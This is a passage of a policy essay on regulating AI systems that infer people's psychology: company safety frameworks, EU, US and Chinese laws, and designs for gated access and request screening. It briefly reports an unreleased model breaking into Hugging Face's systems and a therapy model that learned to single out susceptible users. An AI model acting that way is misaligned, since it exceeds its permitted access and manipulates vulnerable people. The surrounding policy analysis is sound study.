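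## What do AI companies and governments restrict now?

Most rules apply to what an app does after it works out, for example, which nights a lonely user finds hardest. Few rules stop the app from working this out, and several require companies to infer a user's state of mind.

A rule can restrict a model's capabilities, its behavior, who may use it, or the settings where people use it. AI companies have written most of the rules on capabilities. Legislators have focused mainly on behavior and settings, with extra protection for children.

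### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google manages its most serious risks through "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps it.

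A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. That ability must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

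Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments arguably meet the first condition for opinions about policy, since their AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. Nobody has shown that the second condition holds. Harm to one person would not meet it, however severe the harm or thorough the manipulation.

Google sets lower "alert thresholds" to detect when a model may soon reach the full level. If a model does reach it, the company must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must then approve the model before its release. The safeguards can include further safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and checks on users' identity. Gated access is one option, but reaching the full level does not automatically trigger it. Google could also keep developing the model and using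 it internally without these safeguards.

Google may take competitors' models into account when it judges the remaining risk of releasing Gemini. If another public model is equally capable and less well protected, releasing Gemini adds little danger. This approach is reasonable for one company, but if every company followed it, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

The framework separately recommends how securely to store a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. For manipulation it recommends "security level 2+", which takes the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND and adds defences, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

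Google does not think the risk justifies stricter security measures that would substantially hinder innovation. It says that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. The first claim has some support, because most of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off within months. The second is harder to assess because Google does not name the defences.

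Google recommends the same security level for its thresholds on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It reserves higher levels for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. In its April update, Google added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It set these for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) put Gemini 3 Pro below the manipulation threshold. The tests used the methods of the 10,101-person trials described in section 6. The result is a year old and Google has since released newer models, so it is weak evidence about what Gemini can do today. It also comes from text conversations. In March 2026, King wrote that Google would next study how audio, video, images and the ability to act as an agent affect manipulation.

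Some other developers also test for persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses five kinds of risk, including persuasion.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and partly restored it

OpenAI began with a stronger rule than Google's. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical. It would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards.

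In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework*. The revised framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse.

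Google made a similar point about the slow pace of harm, but it kept a threshold and used the point only to limit how much security it recommended. OpenAI's criteria suit a pandemic or an attack on a power grid better than a harm that builds up over many small conversations.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. His complaint is relevant here because standard tests would have missed the effect of Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training.

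In July 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The Code describes this as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

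OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of the Code and of a Californian law, and the framework therefore includes harmful manipulation. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing a model beforehand. The Code asks for measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI's approach does not seem to meet this requirement fully.

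A good argument for monitoring is that an influence operation needs false identities, websites and an audience, which a test of the model alone would not reveal. But if a fraudster drafts a message in ChatGPT and sends it through a dating app, OpenAI can see the draft but not the exchange on the app. The framework's definition of severe harm also includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Romance fraud spreads its losses over thousands of separate victims, so it might never count as a single incident.

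OpenAI is changing its rules again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another had neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes a framework for the new practices as still in preparation. The company's *Safety* news page listed no replacement by 9 November, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, describes its safeguards.

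OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company assessed its new model in September for risks in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The categories did not include persuasion. The 2025 list of risks therefore appears to remain in use.

OpenAI has banned users who tried to manipulate the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed Israeli think tank while hiding their Russian origins. The campaign seems to have reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reports two more cases in October, one Russian and one Iranian. Such bans remove users after OpenAI catches them but don't change what the model can do for everyone else.

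### Company rules for how a model behaves

OpenAI addresses emotional dependence by restricting how its model behaves. The Astra system card sets a general rule that the model should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence. Astra is also trained not to engage in romantic role play with users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, or to pose to them as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of how models handle teenagers' emotional reliance. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the scores do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

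The stricter rules depend on inference because OpenAI has to predict a user's age when it is unknown. If the model could not infer anything about its users, OpenAI would need another check, such as an identity document, to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult.

Anthropic also relies mainly on rules of conduct. In October 2024 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Google and OpenAI frameworks. It acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but judged the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 deals with manipulation more directly. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude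 can change much of its behaviour, but they may not turn it against their own users, such as by having it create false urgency.

These rules are close to section 1's distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, and they would forbid the companion app's remark about the quiet flat. But a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it, as Google's trials of Gemini showed.

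### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal, whichever company's model is involved. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has four conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
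2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that poses as a suitor and persuades the woman with the packed bag to hand over her savings would probably meet all four conditions. The companion app's remark at bedtime might meet the first three but not the fourth, because ten more minutes of conversation is not significant harm. The Act requires what section 1 calls outcome harm, not just process harm.

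The Act's introductory text covers harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could argue that a year of such remarks had caused the woman to lose sleep and friends. This would be hard to prove, because the regulator would have to separate the app's effects from those of the loneliness that led her to it. None of the trials in section 5 lasted longer than about a month, and none measured this kind of damage.

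The Act does not require proof that anyone intended the harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques during training without its developer intending it. This matters for systems like Williams and colleagues' therapy model, which learned to single out susceptible users. The Act still allows lawful psychological treatment and ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

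A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty, again where significant harm is likely. Fear of living alone is not listed, though a lawyer might argue that isolation is part of someone's social situation. The Act's examples concern disadvantaged groups more than private fears.

### Reading emotions at work and in school

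Article 5 also directly restricts one kind of psychological inference by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the system causes no harm. Employers and schools have power over the people they observe, who often cannot refuse, and the Act cites doubts that such systems work reliably across cultures and individuals.

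Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inference from biometric data, which is how the Act defines emotion recognition. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm, so on this reading the ban does not cover analysis of what someone has written.

The ban prohibits an employer from using a camera to judge which call-centre workers are miserable, but it probably does not apply if the employer pastes their emails into a chatbot and asks who sounds close to resigning. Data protection or employment law might still apply. Courts could read the ban more broadly, because the guidelines are not binding. For now, the limit to biometric data excludes most of what language models do, and these models can read emotions from text alone about as well as students do (section 2).

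Outside work and education, the Act classifies biometric emotion recognition as high-risk, which triggers requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Those who use it must generally tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

### Companion chatbots in New York, California and China

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a way to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to refer that user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

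New York's legal definition of an AI companion comes close to describing a product designed for emotional capture. Under this definition, a companion remembers earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. New York allows a product to do all three as long as the company provides the reminders and the crisis referrals.

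California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

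An earlier draft of SB 243 would have addressed engagement directly by restricting the kind of unpredictable rewards that keep people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. An adult in California who says goodnight can therefore still receive the line about the quiet flat, as long as the operator has met its duties on disclosure and suicide. Customers are unlikely to force companies to drop such lines, for the reasons in section 5.

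On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have gated access by the user's age and the product's behaviour, keeping children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill was so broad that it could lead to a total ban on minors using such tools.

China has gone further on emotional dependence. Its Cyberspace Administration published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, and final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and products designed to replace social contact or make users dependent. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship. It also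 required companies to offer an easy way to leave and to stop promptly when a user asked. Nothing in the American laws deals as directly with chatbots that manipulate users who try to say goodbye.

The draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. To comply, companies would have to monitor users' psychological states closely, and they would hold the results in a country where the state has broad access to data.

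### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois has restricted the use of AI in therapy since August 2025, when its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect. The act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Companies may not offer or advertise AI therapy to the public, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients.

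The Act also bars licensed professionals from having AI detect emotions or mental states, which is the clearest restriction on psychological inference in any of these laws. Its wording isn't limited to faces or voices, as the European ban is in the Commission's reading, so it appears to cover detecting emotions from a transcript.

Under the Illinois Act, a therapist in Chicago may not ask a model whether a client's words suggest despair, even though she has the training to recognise a poor answer. The client can paste the same words into a general chatbot at home, because the Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and a general chatbot makes no such claim. If general chatbots help about as much as therapy apps, as a small trial by Kuta and colleagues suggested, then Illinois has restricted the claim to offer therapy more than the activity itself, and has denied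 the tool to some of the people best placed to supervise its use.

### Inference itself is mostly unrestricted

The European emotion ban and the Illinois Act are the only measures here that prohibit inferring someone's state of mind, and both apply only in certain settings. Several others make companies draw such inferences:

| Measure | What it mainly restricts | Status | Effect on psychological inference |
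|---|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation threshold | Release of a highly capable model | Company policy, exploratory | No direct limit |
| OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance | Conduct, with stricter rules for minors | Company policy | Relies on predicting age and noticing distress |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability, through risk assessment | Voluntary, published July 2025 | No direct limit |
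| EU ban on manipulation | Harmful conduct | Applies since February 2025 | No direct limit |
| EU ban on emotion inference | Setting | Applies since February 2025 | Prohibited at work and in education if biometric |
| New York companion law | Conduct | In force since November 2025 | Requires detection of suicidal thoughts |
| California SB 243 | Conduct, with extra duties towards minors | In force since January 2026 | Requires a response when users express suicidal thoughts |
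| Illinois therapy law | Setting | In force since August 2025 | Therapists may not use AI to detect emotions |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Conduct, with extra protection for minors | In force since July 2026 | The draft required assessment of emotions and dependence |

The largest gap concerns adults who slowly become dependent. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks set their threshold at harm on a massive scale, while the American companion laws concentrate on suicide, disclosure and children. An app that gradually replaces an adult's friends may fall below the frameworks' threshold and still comply with those laws. European law could apply, but only after someone proves significant harm.

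Restrictions on fraud have a different gap. The suitor who takes the woman's savings is already committing a crime, and a special law on AI would add little. But if he runs an open model on his own computer, no company can monitor his conversations or close his account. Rules for companion services don't apply to him either, because he isn't offering a service.

Long-term profiles are also lightly regulated, although limiting them seems to have relatively few downsides (section 7). New York includes a chatbot's memory of its user in its definition of a companion but sets no limit on that memory. European data protection law gives extra protection to health information, including some that a company infers, so a company would usually need the woman's explicit consent to store a conclusion that she is depressed, but might not need it to store a note that she dreads an empty flat. Since May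 2025, Utah has barred companies from using what people tell a mental health chatbot to choose or tailor the advertisements shown to them.

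## How would gated access work, and would it reduce harm?

Premise 4 is that restricting access to psychological modelling would prevent more harm than it causes. Hardly anyone has tried this, and most existing rules govern conduct instead, so most of the evidence comes from gated access to other skills. This section follows a single request through each kind of gate.

Suppose the woman with the packed bag has been sending her brother contradictory messages about her partner. He pastes them into a chatbot and writes, "Help me understand what my sister wants." His therapist pastes in the same messages and asks the same question to prepare for their next session. The suitor who is after her savings pastes in messages she sent him and also asks the question, calling her his sister to make the request look innocent. A good model would tell all three that she seems to want to leave her partner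 but is afraid of living alone.

### Structured access

The theory behind most such gates comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). An AI model is a file that can be copied, but people can use the model without having the file. A developer loses control of the file by publishing it, but can instead keep it on its own servers, let people use the model over the internet, monitor what they do, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Structured access means setting this up so that users can't do harm with the model or get around the restrictions by altering or copying it. Shevlane compares it to DNA synthesis laboratories that screen each order before filling it.

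Some controls govern how people use the model. A developer can build these into the model, such as by training it to refuse some requests, or into the access procedure, such as by checking identities. Other controls stop people from modifying the model to remove the restrictions. The developer can do any further training for customers and vet the changes they ask for. Such vetting could have applied when Ibrahim and colleagues used a retraining service on GPT-4o, which made the model warmer and less accurate.

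Shevlane prefers structured access to withholding information because practical knowledge has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to use a technology but too little to misuse it. This is true of psychology, where there is no hazardous recipe to hide. Structured access therefore suits psychological modelling better than Skladany's proposal to remove behavioural science from training data.

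But someone still has to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that turns away customers who want to use its language model to diagnose illnesses. A request for a diagnosis is fairly easy to recognise, but inferring people's psychology is harder to isolate as a use because models make such inferences in nearly everything they do.

### Vetting the user

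Computer security has the most developed programmes for vetting individual users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red also offers models specially trained for tasks such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of OpenAI's own set of advanced requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on, completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2% with Blue access.

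The gate makes a large difference because Red users get help with nearly all of these requests and other users get help with almost none. OpenAI controls access with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations.

This is only an analogy for psychological modelling, since no AI company appears to vet people before letting a model tell them what someone else feels. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because it is hard to imagine ordinary conversation without any reading of people. In security, a company can gate the most dangerous work and leave ordinary programming alone. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, programmers don't need approval for everyday secure development.

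Gating the sister request would mainly hurt the brother, who, unlike the therapist, has no licence to show. Even people with credentials can have trouble. OpenAI requires individuals in the Daybreak programme to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and it does not offer the programme in every region. After finding a fault in its verification process, it removed some users' access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. A few weeks of this is probably tolerable for a security researcher, but not for someone worried about his sister tonight.

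Gated access would work better if it left single requests alone and vetted people who want to analyse many others at once. Few people have an honest reason to rank 10,000 strangers by loneliness, and those who do, such as a charity planning a befriending service, could explain their purpose. Vetting would make it harder to find lonely people to defraud, which is one of the most worrying uses of psychological modelling. A fraudster could still divide the work between many accounts, so the company would have to look for patterns across them.

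### Approving the setting

Another option is to approve an organisation and let it supervise its own users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a biology model offered on these terms. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI began with American companies in April 2026 and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

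OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a separate programme for its general models, permits clinical work and supervised scientific education, among other uses. An organisation with access must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend its access without a refund.

These programmes are analogies too. The nearest proposal for social capabilities is Skladany's proposed exception for specialised medical and educational tools. A clinic can provide two safeguards that a licence check alone does not. Colleagues might notice that a therapist is misusing the model, and the clinic can arrange for a clinician to step in when a client is in danger, as the makers of Kai did.

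But most people who want help understanding someone are not in a clinic. The brother might have to book an appointment to get his answer, and the woman may have no therapist to ask. Restricting perceptive models to clinics would take help away from the people with the fewest alternatives.

Defenders of this design could reply that only the riskiest functions, such as treating someone who is suicidal, need to be restricted to clinics. That is reasonable for treatment, but it does not work for noticing that someone is suicidal, because people may reveal this anywhere, including in a chat about cancelling a phone contract.

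### Withdrawing the feature

The closest commercial precedent is Microsoft's withdrawal of a feature meant to infer people's emotions from images of their faces. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced the decision in June 2022. Microsoft closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It explained that experts do not agree on what an emotion is, and that the link between expressions and feelings varies between regions, groups and uses. It also cited privacy concerns and said customers could use the feature to discriminate against people or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft kept the technology for some controlled accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

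Under Microsoft's new "Limited Access" policy, customers who wanted to identify people from their faces had to apply and explain why. The policy also covered speaker recognition and the professional version of the company's tool for creating synthetic voices. But Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from general use, along with features that guessed attributes such as gender and age.

The worries about privacy and discrimination also apply to reading emotions from language. Microsoft's doubts about whether faces reveal feelings apply less easily, because models judge emotions from people's own words at least as accurately as students do (section 2). A company that withdrew this ability would therefore be removing something that often works.

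The withdrawal was also narrower than it first appeared because it applied only to the Azure Face service, as Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard* points out. Microsoft promised careful analysis of other systems that infer emotions, according to a statement reprinted in Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*.

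Microsoft's face service returned a score for each emotion, so Microsoft could withdraw the feature by no longer returning the scores. A language model has no separate emotion feature to withdraw. A developer could train a chatbot never to state what a third person feels, but the chatbot would still use its understanding of that person when drafting a message to them. The brother and the therapist would lose the explanations they asked for, but the suitor doesn't need one because he can ask for a message meant to get a reply.

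Withdrawal works better for products that have a distinct output. If a company sold a tool that gave each customer a loneliness score, it could withdraw the score without changing its chatbot.

### Limiting the data

The remaining design restricts what a model knows about a particular person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this matters. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's full transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would.

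The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The simulations gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers. The study's headline figure of 85% is 69 divided by 81, so it measures the simulations' accuracy relative to people's own consistency, which is less impressive than being right 85% of the time.

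The same measure fell to 71% when the model had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and was 79% when it had a random fifth of the interview. The simulations were less successful at predicting choices in games with real money, where the interviews did not significantly reduce the average error.

In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which matched 72.8% of people's answers, while the people themselves matched 79.5% when asked again. A better model helped, but in the original study, giving the same model more information about a person also improved its predictions, which is the case for restricting data. Predicting someone's view on taxes is very different from learning what she fears, and the study did not test whether such a simulation makes persuasion more effective.

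The team planned two levels of access to the simulations. Researchers could freely see combined results for fixed questions. To put new questions to individual simulations, they would have to pass a review, accept audits and agree not to use the results commercially. Participants would have 25 years in which to withdraw their data. The later version is more restrictive. It does not release the interviews or the simulations built from them to the public, but researchers can apply for participants' survey answers with identifying details removed.

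Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The participants consented only to academic research, so the company cannot use their data. Gated access protects that data but does not restrict the method, because anyone can download the code for building simulations from interviews.

This restriction on a social capability is in use, but only in one academic project. Extending it to chatbots is a proposal. A rule might require a company to delete intimate disclosures after a short time, or to ask before storing conclusions such as "dreads being alone". It might also bar a company from using old conversations to keep someone talking, but still allow their use to notice a crisis, because a model that remembers nothing could miss a change in the woman's behaviour (section 7).

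The suitor can get round such limits by keeping her messages himself and pasting them in whenever he needs advice. Data limits do much more against a company that would otherwise build the profile, which is the case that vetting users cannot deal with. The designs would treat the three people as follows:

| Design | The brother | The therapist | The fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Refused, because he has no credential | Gets an answer after a check | Refused, unless he borrows an account or uses another model |
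| Approved settings | Must go through a clinic | Gets an answer at work | Has to use another model |
| Withdrawn feature | Gets no explanation of her feelings | Gets no explanation either | Can still ask for a message that will work on her |
| Limited data | Gets an answer from the messages he pastes in | Gets an answer from what her client has shared | Gets an answer too, but no profile from the company |

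Data limits are the only design that still gives the brother full help, but they do the least to stop this fraudster. The designs that would stop the fraudster depend on who is asking or where, because he and the brother ask the same question.

### Screening the requests

A company could instead give everyone access and screen their requests. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes how Anthropic does this for biology using classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests. When they flag a request to Claude Fable 5 about virology or toxicology, a less capable model answers it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this makes Fable unsuitable for professional biology research until the company can offer researchers trusted access.

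Screening works badly when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests like the one about the sister, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are manipulative. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulative requests would flag 900 and miss 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000, that adds 49,950 false alarms. Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged requests, or 1.8%, would be manipulative.

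These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how common such requests are or how well a detector would identify them. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 85% fewer wrong flags | 900 | About 7,490 | 11% |
| Ten times as many manipulative requests | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
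| A second check on every flagged request, equally accurate and independent | 810 | About 2,500 | 24% |

An improvement of 85% is plausible. According to IntuitionLabs, an update to Anthropic's classifiers in August 2026 reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about that much. With help from experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifiers should flag and retrained the classifiers. They still block some low-risk questions. Even with the same improvement here, about eight in nine flags would be wrong.

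The assumption that the detector catches 90% of manipulative requests is also generous. If the suitor and the brother write the same words about similar messages, no detector can use the text to tell them apart. A detector would do better with someone who later asks for a message about a frozen bank account, or who gives their "sister" a different name every day. But finding such patterns requires monitoring private conversations over time, which creates the kind of record that data limits are supposed to prevent.

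The harm from a wrong flag depends on how flagged requests are handled. If the chatbot refused them all, it would turn away nearly 50,000 people to stop 900. If human reviewers spent two minutes on each, they would need about 1,700 hours, most of it spent reading about innocent families' troubles. The chatbot could instead suggest that the user ask his sister directly. That would do the brother no harm, but the suitor would ignore it.

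### What a delay would achieve

People who are denied access to a gated model can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months, so gating the leading models mostly delays misuse.

The delay may be even shorter for social skills, because they don't seem to require the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Park and colleagues' later version, after further training on participants' survey answers, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B predicted answers with 75.2% accuracy, slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 without such training.

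Even in computer security, some experts think that restricting access to a model withholds little that other models don't already provide. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline. The security expert Alex Stamos told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

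A delay is still useful in security because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It reported them to Google, which fixed the vulnerability before OpenAI announced it. A fix like this protects everyone who updates the browser, even if they have never heard of the flaw. There is no similar update for loneliness. Banks might use the time to add checks on unusual transfers, but they could do that without early access to a model.

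The best reply to this objection is that an imperfect gate can still deter people. Running a model at home takes some effort, and many fraudsters would rather use a convenient commercial service, where the company can keep records and close accounts. But this is a stronger reason for monitoring an open service for abuse than for turning away people like the brother.

The argument for delay would be stronger if a closed model became far better than every open one at planning a long conversation around someone's state of mind. The results of Rocca and colleagues' word game hint that such a gap may exist, but the game did not involve influencing anyone.

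### When the company wants the attachment

Vetting users doesn't protect them from the company that runs a companion app (section 1). If that company earns more when the woman stays up talking, it has little reason to restrict her late-night use.

A gate could apply to the businesses that build such apps. When Shevlane wrote, companies needed OpenAI's approval to build products on GPT-3, and OpenAI was keen to prevent them from making open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of its own. The change was not necessarily reckless, because the company had better safety training by then. But nobody outside OpenAI had a say in it, and a company can remove a self-imposed gate whenever it wants.

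Shevlane recognises that developers with commercial interests may make poor decisions about access. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, or that a central organisation could host many developers' models and decide who may use each one. For companion apps, a company might need a licence to sell emotional companionship. But a regulator would need a standard for granting licences, and the obvious one is how the app treats people. The regulator would then be enforcing rules of conduct, with the added power to keep an app off the market until it complied.

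### Who would hold the keys

Outside control can shift the problem to the government. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same day, Anthropic received permission to restore its strongest security model, Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

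The process was hard for outsiders to follow. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models. In September, a coalition from the left and right called on the White House to publish its framework for reviewing such models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read the framework and that open-source developers had largely been left out.

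AI companies also gain influence when they control who can use their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the two companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools. In psychology, the same arrangement could give a large hospital chain access to a perceptive model but leave a village counsellor without one.

Shevlane replies that open access does not spread power evenly either. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still benefit most, because they have the legal authority to use them. An employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Similarly, an employer with thousands of staff emails can gain more from a model that infers emotions than any of the staff can. Shevlane also argues that releasing a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it. To have that say,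 they need institutions that make rules for everyone.

This is a good argument for regulating employers, and it explains why the European Union singled out workplaces and schools. It is a weaker argument for letting governments control who may use a perceptive model. Governments already hold a great deal of data about their citizens, and could use such a model to search people's writing for signs of disloyalty. Evidence that AI persuasion changes elections is still weak, but this surveillance would not depend on persuasion. A published rule that applied to ministries as well as companies would be less risky than a private list of approved users.

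### Alternatives to a gate

Broadly restricting access to psychological modelling would probably do more harm than good. It would burden people like the brother every day, while a determined fraudster could use another model and a companion company could give itself access. Premise 4 is more plausible for narrow restrictions, such as limits on stored profiles and on reading strangers in bulk. Those restrictions would also need to work better than measures that leave access open.

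Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures, but telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. Voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Disclosing the AI's goal might work better, because the harm in Sabour and colleagues' experiment came from a goal that participants did not know about. For example, a financial chatbot could be required to state that its owner earns a commission on the fund it recommends. Researchers need to test whether people would take any notice.

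Rules of conduct deal with emotional capture more directly than restrictions on psychological modelling do. A rule that companion apps must let people leave without pressure would remove the apps' stock pleas not to leave, and the brother would notice no difference. Restricting psychological modelling would not remove these pleas, because they need almost no insight into the user. A conduct rule is harder to enforce when a model manipulates only a few susceptible users, and it would do little to deter a fraudster who is already breaking the law.

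Audits can help with enforcement. A regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' automated test of how chatbots respond to goodbyes every month at little cost. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that auditors should also pose as unusually lonely or dependent users, because a model may behave well with everyone else. Auditors could run both tests from outside the company, but they would need its records to find out whether people become dependent over a year.

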